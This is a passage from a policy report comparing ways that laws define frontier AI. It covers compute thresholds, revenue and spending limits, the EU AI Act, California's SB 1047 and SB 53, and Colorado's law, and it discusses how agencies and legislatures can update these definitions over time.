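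At this chip speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP reaches $100 million at $1.44 an hour. It costs $104 million at $1.50 and $97 million at $1.40, so a disagreement over ten cents could decide whether the law applies. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to use their reasonable assessment of the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training. A company with its own data centre couldn't have used its own running costs instead, even if they were lower. But cloud prices vary with the type of chip and the length of the contract, and the developer would have chosen which ones to average.

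The bill's $10 million floor for fine-tuning would have mattered much less. To be covered, a fine-tuning run also had to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $42 million at $2 an hour. Prices would have to fall by about three-quarters before the floor excluded any run that met the compute requirement.

### SB 53's revenue limit

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. An expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had just advised that compute works best as a simple first filter. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then agreed to limit the bill to developers that also had annual revenue above $100 million. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that this would avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and that Anthropic had recently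 used the same figure in its transparency proposal.

By September the limit was $500 million. In its analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new figure therefore looks more like a political compromise than an assessment of which companies are dangerous.

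The September amendments also created a lighter set of duties for companies below the limit, which would have had none under the July amendment. The enacted law kept both tiers:

| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Frontier developer above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report when releasing a model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
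| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish, follow and review every year |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state regular summaries of any assessments |
| Staff who report dangers | Protected | Protected, with an anonymous internal channel |

A smaller developer can therefore publish a complete release report without discussing risk. The revenue limit also affects enforcement. According to the committee's September analysis, the civil penalty applies to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that fine.

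The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They said it applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, overlooking its lighter duties for smaller frontier developers. But Newsom's expert group had also called generic limits on developer size "generally undesirable", because small companies can build influential and risky models, as China's DeepSeek had shown, and because a size limit could cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 still has the first problem, but it avoids the second because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales isn't a frontier developer unless it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

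### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some researchers would make the company the main object of the law. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it ships, but they supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in one part of it can make a safe product elsewhere dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since their models depend on continuous monitoring and on the security of the company around them.

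Some risks don't come from any particular model. A foreign government could steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret from a developer and build its own powerful model. Or a developer might have a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. A law that regulates each model separately would probably miss both cases.

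Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 53 leaves this unclear when a model is given a new agent scaffold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it trains, stores or runs. It would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not it called the result a new model.

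A company-wide duty would also include the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as long as Anthropic itself was covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative trigger that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Michigan's House Bill 4668 set much lower spending thresholds. In late 2025, the bill covered companies that had spent at least $100 million over the past year and had put at least $5 million into one model, with no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. At the chip price used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of California's threshold.

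A spending test still requires some difficult accounting. If a company uses the same chips to serve customers during the day and train models at night, someone has to decide how much of the chips' cost counts as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft also covers only work aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could dispute whether its work fits that description. Still, accountants routinely divide shared costs, and only a handful of companies spend close to $1 billion.

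### Which developers a money test can miss

A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, sell nothing and train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. Investment isn't revenue, so under SB 53 the start-up would be a frontier developer but not a large one, and it wouldn't need a safety framework. The $1 billion spending test would cover it if it spent just over a third of its money on research in one year. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company can build, but a worse guide to whether it can afford to comply.

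SB 53's revenue test also reacts late because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue rises from $450 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The draft spending test would react sooner because it includes planned spending.

Revenue is a particularly poor measure for developers that release their model weights for anyone to download. Such a company may earn little from a model that millions of people run, and it can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a dangerous ability. Testing before release is therefore especially important, but low revenue exempts the company from SB 53's requirement to publish a framework for that testing. SB 1047's cost threshold avoided this problem because a training run costs the same whether the developer sells the model or gives it away.

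The main difficulty with foreign companies is checking their figures. AGORA's copy of SB 53 refers to "annual gross revenues" without limiting them to sales in California or the United States, so a Chinese company with large sales at home could count as large. But if the company is privately owned, California may have little way to verify its accounts. A spending test would be even harder to check, because it depends on internal records that companies rarely publish.

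Companies could also try to avoid a limit based on spending or revenue by splitting themselves up. SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which are companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share its owner. This covers a small laboratory owned by a large technology group, but the law's definitions don't say what "control" means, so it is less clear whether they cover a laboratory in which such a group holds a large minority stake. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no affiliate rule, but they argue that courts and regulators already have ways to look behind corporate structures, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Their argument is persuasive for the biggest developers, but less so for a company near the limit that few people are watching.

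Entity-based regulation is weakest if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it would not be enough in that case, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how governments should regulate those companies' systems. If only a few such companies could build systems that posed, say, biological risks, a second entity-based law with a different trigger might cover them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small for long. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules.

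### How money tests age

| Test | Effect of inflation | Effect of cheaper computing | Effect of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-cost floor (SB 1047) | Little, because the floor rises with prices | Excludes more models | Excludes more capable models |
| Revenue limit (SB 53) | Slowly covers more companies | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Research-spending limit (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Slowly covers more companies unless lawmakers adjust it | Depends on whether companies spend the savings on more research | Depends on whether companies spend the savings on more research |

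The cost floor goes out of date fastest. Suppose the price per FLOP falls 30% a year from the $2 example, while general inflation is 3%. After three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $48 million. SB 1047 would have adjusted its floor for inflation every year from 2026, so the floor rises to about $109 million, which buys 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every year, a model just under the floor is as capable as one that would have taken about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. The law would therefore exempt models equivalent to 18 times its original compute threshold, compared with eight times without the cost floor.

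SB 53's definitions don't adjust the revenue limit for inflation. At 3% inflation, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Growth in the AI market will probably matter more, since a company with $20 million in revenue that doubles its sales every year passes the limit in five years. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, this tier is meant to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. A company with $500 million in sales should still be able to afford a safety framework in ten years, so the revenue limit should stay fairly well suited to that aim. But SB 53 requires developers to pass both the revenue limit and the compute threshold, so an efficient model below the compute threshold isn't covered by this tier even if its developer earns $50 billion a year.

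Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending limit to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. That seems right for the next few years. In the longer run, $1 billion could become an ordinary research budget. Epoch AI's median projection is that the largest training cluster alone will cost $200 billion in 2030. By then, a limit meant for five to ten American companies could cover many more.

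Lawmakers could stop a training-cost floor from drifting by linking it to the price of computing instead of consumer prices. If the price per FLOP halved, the $100 million floor would fall to $50 million. At the starting price of $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the linked floor would always equal the price of that much computing. It would then be a compute threshold expressed in dollars, and better algorithms would make it out of date as they do other compute thresholds.

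## How would each kind of definition sort the same six systems?

Compute thresholds, capability tests, lists of uses and revenue limits go wrong in different ways, which are easier to compare on the same examples. Suppose that the best AI model of a year ago scored 60 out of 100 on a general benchmark, and that these six invented systems are on the market today:

- A, the biggest model. A large laboratory trained it with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It scores 72.
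- B, the strongest model. Another large laboratory with better algorithms trained it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It scores 80.
- C, the distilled student. A small firm with €20 million in yearly revenue trained it on a stronger model's answers, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP in all. Its score varies between 59 and 61 from run to run.
- D, the agent. A developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and released its weights for anyone to download. Another firm, which has trained nothing, runs the model inside an agent that it sells to offices. The model scores 52 alone and 66 in the agent.
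- E, the hiring classifier. A small software company trained it with 10^12 FLOP to rank job applicants.
- F, the protein model. A biotechnology start-up trained it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP on protein sequences alone. It can't answer the benchmark's questions.

Both large laboratories earn more than $500 million a year, so SB 53's revenue limit doesn't exempt them from the law's full duties. The table also applies Article 51 of the AI Act, Colorado's SB 26-189 on consequential decisions, and an invented "year-earlier rule", which covers any model that matches the best model from a year earlier on the benchmark. The last column applies the lower threshold for biological data in Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force.

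| System | SB 53 | EU Article 51 | Year-earlier rule | Colorado | Biology threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, biggest model | Yes, full duties | Yes | Yes | Depends on use | No |
| B, strongest model | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on use | No |
| C, distilled student | No | Probably not | Borderline | Depends on use | No |
| D, agent | No | Yes, for the model | Depends on the scaffold | Depends on use | No |
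| E, hiring classifier | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| F, protein model | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### The disputed answers

SB 53 doesn't cover B, the strongest model on the market, because its developer trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP. If that developer had also trained a model above the threshold, it would be a large frontier developer, but its safety framework would only have to cover that model. Under AGORA's copy of the statute, such a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report serious incidents involving its smaller foundation models. Anthropic appears to be in roughly this position with most of its 2026 Claude models.

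C is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but its developer could easily be wrong about that. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a firm could properly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but include the compute the teacher used to write any non-public training text, including answers that the student's developer threw away. A firm that counted only the answers it kept might be over the threshold without knowing it.

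The European Commission could also designate C. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scalability is the most likely ground, because a small model is cheap to run in many copies. Under the year-earlier rule, C's status would depend on which run the regulator used.

D is in the EU category because of the model inside the agent. The duties normally fall on the company that trained the model, even though it gave the weights away, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The agent firm has only the duties of a system provider. But if the model's developer released it outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, the guidelines treat the agent firm as the model's provider once it sells the agent there. The agent firm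 would then have to evaluate the model for systemic risks, even though it trained nothing.

D's model meets the year-earlier rule only inside the agent, so a regulator using a plain test setup would leave it out. If the rule covered systems as well as models, as Brundage and colleagues propose, the agent would qualify and the rule's duties would apply to its maker.

In Colorado, the status of A, B, C and D depends on how they are used. If an employer's staff use one of them only to summarize applications for a person to read, Colorado's law excludes that use. If they use it to rank the applicants and the ranking affects who gets the job, the law applies to the employer. Even then, the developer of D's model would probably have no duties, because the law exempts a company whose component ends up in a covered tool without its actual knowledge, and a developer that lets anyone download its weights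 rarely knows who is using them.

E is the clearest case under Colorado's law, which lists ranking as a way software can influence a decision. The AI Act also covers E, but through its list of high-risk uses rather than Article 51. The EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products start in August 2028.

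### The protein model and the biology threshold

SB 53 doesn't cover F. F was trained with far too little compute, and it isn't a foundation model, because its developer neither trained it on broad data nor designed it for general output. The law still wouldn't cover a protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover F. F is above 10^23 FLOP, where the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, but it doesn't generate language, images or video. The guidelines exclude even a model trained with 10^24 FLOP if it can only play chess or predict the weather. The Commission can't designate F either, because that power also covers only general-purpose models.

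The year-earlier rule misses F because the benchmark tests general knowledge. On a test of protein design, F might beat every other model on the list.

Executive Order 14110 dealt with this problem by setting a second threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*). The case for a lower number is strong. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took far less compute than frontier language models. It also describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours, MegaSyn found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted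 would be at least as deadly.

But the order's threshold would probably have missed MegaSyn at any size, because that tool designs drug molecules and doesn't learn mainly from biological sequences. The word "primarily" is another weakness. The law journal article notes that regulators may be unable to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and that models trained on mixed data are hard to classify.

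F's developer could use this to get out of the category by adding slightly more ordinary text than protein data, which would bring the share of biological data below half. Training compute would roughly double to 4 × 10^23 FLOP, still far below the general threshold. With the $2-an-hour chip from the training-cost example, the extra training would cost about $280,000. The model would probably know about as much about proteins as before.

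A threshold this low would affect university departments, which could afford the roughly $140,000 that a run of 10^23 FLOP costs. It would also cover protein models, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. The order only required reports, so the burden would have been modest. A law that required a full safety framework at 10^23 FLOP would be much harder to justify.

### The same abilities three years later

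Suppose the compute needed for any ability halves every year. After three years, a developer can match each of the six systems with an eighth of the compute. The next table applies the same tests to these copies. Where an answer has changed, the old one is in parentheses.

| Copy of | Training FLOP | SB 53 | EU Article 51 | Year-earlier rule | Colorado | Biology threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
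| A | 5 × 10^25 | No (was yes) | Yes, but easier to rebut | No (was yes) | Depends on use | No |
| B | 7.5 × 10^24 | No | No (was yes) | No (was yes) | Depends on use | No |
| C | 10^24 | No | No (was probably not) | No (was borderline) | Depends on use | No |
| D | 3.75 × 10^24 | No | No (was yes) | No (was depends on the scaffold) | Depends on use | No |
| E | about 10^11 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
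| F | 2.5 × 10^22 | No | No | No | No | No (was yes) |

Only the Colorado column stays the same. In the first table, each system except C clearly meets at least one test, and C is borderline. Three years later, a government that had adopted all five tests would clearly cover only the copies of A and E, plus any general model that a business used for a consequential decision.

The year-earlier column assumes that the best models have kept improving, so that a score of 80 is well behind the best model of year two. A rule tied to a fixed year, like the one in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, would still cover the copies of A and B.

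The results in the compute columns don't depend much on the exact rate. At Gundlach's estimate of 1.6× a year, the slowest of the main ones, the compute needed falls about fourfold in three years. The copy of A would then take 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and still fall just outside SB 53. The copies of D and F would also drop out of their categories. B's copy, at about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would stay above the EU threshold, as would A's. The biology threshold goes out of date especially quickly in this example, because if compute needs halve every year, a copy of F takes 10^23 FLOP after 12 months, which is not above the threshold.

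The original models keep their status under the compute thresholds because their training totals are fixed. SB 53 would still cover the original A after three years, and A's developer would have to report a serious incident involving it. The developer of the copy trained with less compute would not have to report one, even if the two models had identical abilities.

Laboratories that keep spending heavily on compute also remain covered. A model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP three years from now would have abilities that would take 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP to reach today, and California law would still classify it as a frontier model.

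### The four kinds side by side

| Kind | Certainty before training | Ease of checking | Resistance to avoidance | Rate of ageing | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High, except near the threshold | Fairly easy with access to records | Good for leading models, poor for others | Fast | Very low if the threshold is high |
| Capability | Low | Hard | Fair if the regulator runs hidden tests | Slow for the wording, fast for the tests | High |
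| Use | High for single-purpose tools, low for general ones | Hard from outside | Weak where human involvement decides | Slow | Moderate, and spread over many firms |
| Developer size | High | Easy for companies with audited accounts | Good if affiliates count | Slow | Very low |

A compute threshold gives developers the most useful early indication of whether a definition covers their system. With the Commission's 30% margin, a developer that reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the EU threshold. Outside that range, an honest estimate shows which side the model is on before training starts. A capability definition can't do this because, as Recital 111 of the AI Act notes, a model's full capabilities may be better understood only after it is on the market. A revenue limit is more certain than compute because it uses past accounts.

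Compute is also easier to check than capability because cloud providers keep billing records. To check a capability claim, an outside evaluator needs much deeper access to the model, which developers have been reluctant to give. The law journal article adds that it is far harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. That matters most for a definition based on dangerous abilities, because a developer that wants to be exempt has to show that its model lacks them.

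A developer can always avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model, but doing so sets back companies well above the threshold much more than companies near it. If compute needs halve every year, A's laboratory would have to wait two years to get the same ability from 10^26 FLOP, and by then its rivals would be far ahead. A laboratory planning a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would need to wait only about three months. The article also mentions the risk that developers will split up their training or outsource part of it, and notes proposals to monitor computing use below the threshold.

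Developers can get around capability tests in subtler ways. Without a standard method, a developer or a friendly auditor can choose methods that produce a low score. Use-based laws are easier to avoid, as New York City's hiring law showed.

The cost of compliance for small firms depends on who has to prove what. C's developer can settle its position under SB 53 by adding up its compute, whereas under the rule from a year earlier it would have to run the benchmark, probably several times, and might have to argue about the result. The EU's maximum fines are also larger relative to revenue for a small company. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore three-quarters of a year's revenue for C's developer, but 3% for a laboratory with billions in revenue.

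Colorado's law imposes costs on more businesses because its definition of a deployer covers any business in the state that uses a covered tool, whatever its size. A small employer that uses E must notify applicants, explain rejections and keep records for three years. Each of these duties costs much less than a safety framework, but thousands of businesses may have to meet them.

### Which errors matter for which aim

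For a law meant to keep governments informed about the newest models, SB 53's worst error is missing B. Regulators would learn about A, which scores 72, but not about B, which scores 80. The year-earlier rule does much better because it covers A and B now and drops them once the frontier has advanced. Article 51 also covers A and B, but it presumes that D's model, which scores only 52, poses systemic risk. Three years later, it still covers the copy of A. The EU's rebuttal procedure could correct both of these over-inclusive results, though that would take some paperwork.

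The judgement reverses if the law aims to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that any model scoring 70 or more can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. A and B are then dangerous today, and their copies will be just as dangerous in three years. The copies are also cheaper to train. At $2 per chip-hour, training A costs about $560 million and training its copy costs about $70 million, so many more companies can afford the copy. A law meant to prevent catastrophe therefore fails seriously if it drops the copies, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

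The EU's rebuttal procedure could make that failure worse. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, which would be true of the copy of A, so a dangerous model that is three years behind could leave the category. The best model on the market could not leave, however well its developer had protected it, because the guidelines don't accept planned or existing safeguards as grounds for leaving.

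Leaving out F is a problem only for the second aim. A list of leading general-purpose models doesn't need to include a protein model, but a law against biological weapons that omits F has a large gap. A lower compute threshold would cover F for a short time, but it would also catch many harmless models. A test of what such a model can design would last longer, although it would need specialist evaluators and sensitive information about weapons.

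The compute and capability tests fail completely on fairness in hiring and lending, since none of them covers E in either table. That would be a serious error only if lawmakers relied on them to protect job applicants. Colorado's law covers E in both tables, and its errors would likely come from misjudging how much the ranking influenced the employer's decision. But it would not cover a dangerous model that nobody uses to make decisions about people.

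## What legal tools let a definition change without a new law?

A legislature that expects its definition to go out of date can choose wording that adjusts automatically or let a regulator change it. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds every year, while under SB 53 a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Letting an agency set the threshold

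California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update two compute thresholds by regulation, one for initial training and one for fine-tuning, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The updates were meant to keep the thresholds applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the changes. Its members would have included experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, plus one person from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

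The agency could have changed only the numbers, so if training compute had stopped being a useful measure, it couldn't have switched to another one.

The agency's evidence would also have been one-sided. It would have had to consider how much compute developers had used to train *covered* models that seemed likely to cause critical harm. Every covered model was already above the threshold, so this evidence could show that the threshold was too low but never that it was too high. The agency would have needed scientific papers or outside comments to learn that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP was dangerous.

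Executive Order 14110 gave the US Commerce Department a wider power to define, and regularly update, "the set of technical conditions" for the models and computing clusters that companies had to report. The department could therefore have added a capability test or dropped compute. This was useful because the order's interim conditions had gaps. For example, its condition for clusters applied to a single data centre able to perform 10^20 operations a second, but Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that researchers were finding ways to spread training across several sites.

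The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 figure for models, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later. A president doesn't need Congress to give an agency this kind of task or to cancel one that a previous president assigned.

### The EU's delegated acts

Article 51(3) of the AI Act puts a similar power in a statute. The European Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the compute thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technological changes, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, make this necessary. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission can replace the 10^25 threshold with another number but can't abolish the systemic-risk category.

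Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is a weighted vote of the member states. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

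If legislators do nothing, a new European threshold takes effect, whereas California's old threshold stays in place. The European threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026 because the Commission has to act first.

The Commission must use its power to make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". If the leading models come to need less compute, it can lower the compute threshold. It would have more trouble justifying a lower threshold just to keep covering an ability that was exceptional in 2025 but common by 2028.

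The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It doesn't have to wait for Parliament or the Council. But it has to find each model first and make a separate decision about it.

### How SB 53 lost its rulemaking power

In July 2025, SB 53 still included a power much like SB 1047's. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the 10^26 threshold would have defined a "large developer" until January 1, 2027. After that, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation. If the Attorney General issued no regulations, the original definition would have continued.

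The Attorney General couldn't use that power to add developers that had few resources or were well behind the frontier. If such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The enacted version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), dropped that duty and kept only the finding that more legislation might one day be needed.

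The legislature removed the Attorney General's power in early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the deletion among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told a hearing that the Department of Technology would send the legislature an annual report instead, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

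Another September change probably mattered more. In the July version, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP also had duties for its other foundation models, unless its safety protocol excluded them as posing no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments ended those duties for all models below the threshold. Under the July wording, once Anthropic had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP, the Claude models it trained with less would also have been covered, without anyone updating the threshold.

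The California Department of Technology's report must recommend whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department says it must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. It can recommend any wording, including a capability test, so its advice can go further than SB 1047's regulations could have, but it cannot put that advice into effect.

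The first report is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists deadlines through 2039. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, about six months before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below the threshold. The department can still consider the disclosure because the statute requires it to assess "recent evidence". The report is separate from the review that Governor Newsom's office announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which recommended mandatory safety standards.

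The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the annual report as the legislature's response to efficiency gains that could put more capable models under the threshold. The reports ensure only that the legislature gets advice, although the law firm BCLP writes in *From veto to victory* that they ensure the regulation "stays current". If legislators act on the first report in an ordinary 2027 bill, the change will take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comment period closed. At the 16-month doubling time the Reason Foundation uses for algorithmic efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability will have more than halved in those 19 months.

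| Tool | What it can change | Who can stop it | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 regulations (vetoed) | Two compute thresholds | The Board of Frontier Models or a court | Yearly rulemaking |
| Commerce Department rule under Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Any technical condition | A court or a later president | Federal rulemaking |
| EU delegated act | Compute thresholds and benchmarks | Parliament, the Council or the EU courts | Three to six months for objections |
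| EU designation | The status of one model | The EU courts | Finding and assessing the model |
| SB 53 annual report | Nothing directly | Legislators who do nothing | About a year for a new statute |

### What federal law allows an agency to do

If Congress wrote a definition of frontier AI and told an agency to update it, the agency would have to take public comment and then normally wait 30 to 60 days before a final rule took effect. For rules with large economic effects, review by OIRA, a White House office, typically adds several more months, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

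If the process takes 18 months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.8 in that time. A compute threshold that was right when the agency proposed it would then be nearly three times too high when it takes effect. The agency could partly correct for this by setting the threshold it expects to need on the effective date.

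Congress can also speed up rulemaking by setting a deadline, shortening the comment period or exempting the rule from some steps. An agency can skip steps on its own if it has "good cause", but a company could challenge that in court, and efficiency gains that everyone expected would be weak grounds for claiming an emergency.

Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and give it only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. This limits agencies little where Congress has expressly told them to define a term and more where they rely on an implied power. Agencies may also write more cautious rules to avoid lawsuits.

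Even an express power to update a definition can be too narrow. For example, an agency told to update "the compute threshold" may lack the authority to add a capability test.

The major questions doctrine could stop an agency from using a broad power to add capability tests to a definition. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical licensing scheme in which Congress tells the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to set and update the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The bureau uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that reaches leading abilities with little compute. A court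 might find that "technical conditions" wasn't clear enough to authorize such a large expansion.

Congress can avoid that argument by naming capability tests in the statute. The hypothetical shows why a drafter should list alternatives to compute even if no agency needs them yet.

The nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on delegating lawmaking power, requires a statute to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for a stricter test that would leave agencies only the details. The court kept the lenient test in 2025, when it upheld a federal fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. A definition with a stated purpose and a list of factors should therefore survive, though a scheme that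 affects much of the economy needs more guidance than a minor technical one.

These doctrines constrain Congress and federal agencies, so they weren't the reason California took the power away from its Attorney General. State agencies follow their own state's procedures.

### Two precedents from export controls

The United States revised its 1990s export limits on supercomputers, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), again and again. These were the limits, by date of announcement, for sales to civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China and Russia:

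| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit stayed the same for almost four years, and then presidents raised it five times in 30 months. Congress slowed the process with a 1997 law that required the president to give it 180 days' notice before a higher limit could take effect, though a 2000 law cut that to 60 days. The limit had still risen 27-fold by January 2002.

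Raising the MTOPS threshold couldn't fix the measure itself, because buyers could link many ordinary machines into a cluster without needing a licence for any single machine. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which weights processors by type. The agency could change the threshold fairly easily, but changing the measure took more than ten years.

The agency behind the AI chip rules moved faster but had a different problem. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the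 same processing performance but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second.

The bureau announced a new rule on October 17, 2023. The rule dropped the link-speed condition, so the A800 now needed a licence, and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which one of the new rule's lower tiers began. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too. The letter worked much like an EU designation, since it applied to a particular product without another general rule.

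The 2022 chip export rule covered a chip only if it met every condition, so a designer could avoid the rule by making a chip that failed one of them. SB 1047 had the same weakness because a model had to meet both its compute and cost thresholds to be covered.

Other agencies couldn't easily match the bureau's speed, because Congress has exempted most export rules from the ordinary comment procedure and the bureau also waived the usual 30-day wait in 2023. Even so, the bureau took a year to close a gap that Nvidia had found in weeks.

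The computer limits went up in the 1990s, which pleased the companies that had to follow them. A threshold aimed at a fixed level of danger has to go down as algorithms improve. Each reduction would put new duties on companies that had none, giving them good reason to oppose it or sue. The 1990s record therefore suggests that a government can change a number often, but it is weaker evidence that a government can often make one stricter.

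### Wording that adjusts by itself

A legislature can avoid some of these delays by writing the adjustment into the statute. A law meant to track the frontier could set its threshold at a tenth of the largest recent training run. Suppose the five largest runs of the past two years used 10^28, 6 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26, 4 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. One company's run would then raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt the other four. Using a tenth of the median instead would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 and cover all five.

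Either version needs accurate figures for training runs that companies often keep secret. The number should also stay fixed for a year at a time, or a rival's announcement could change a developer's duties halfway through training.

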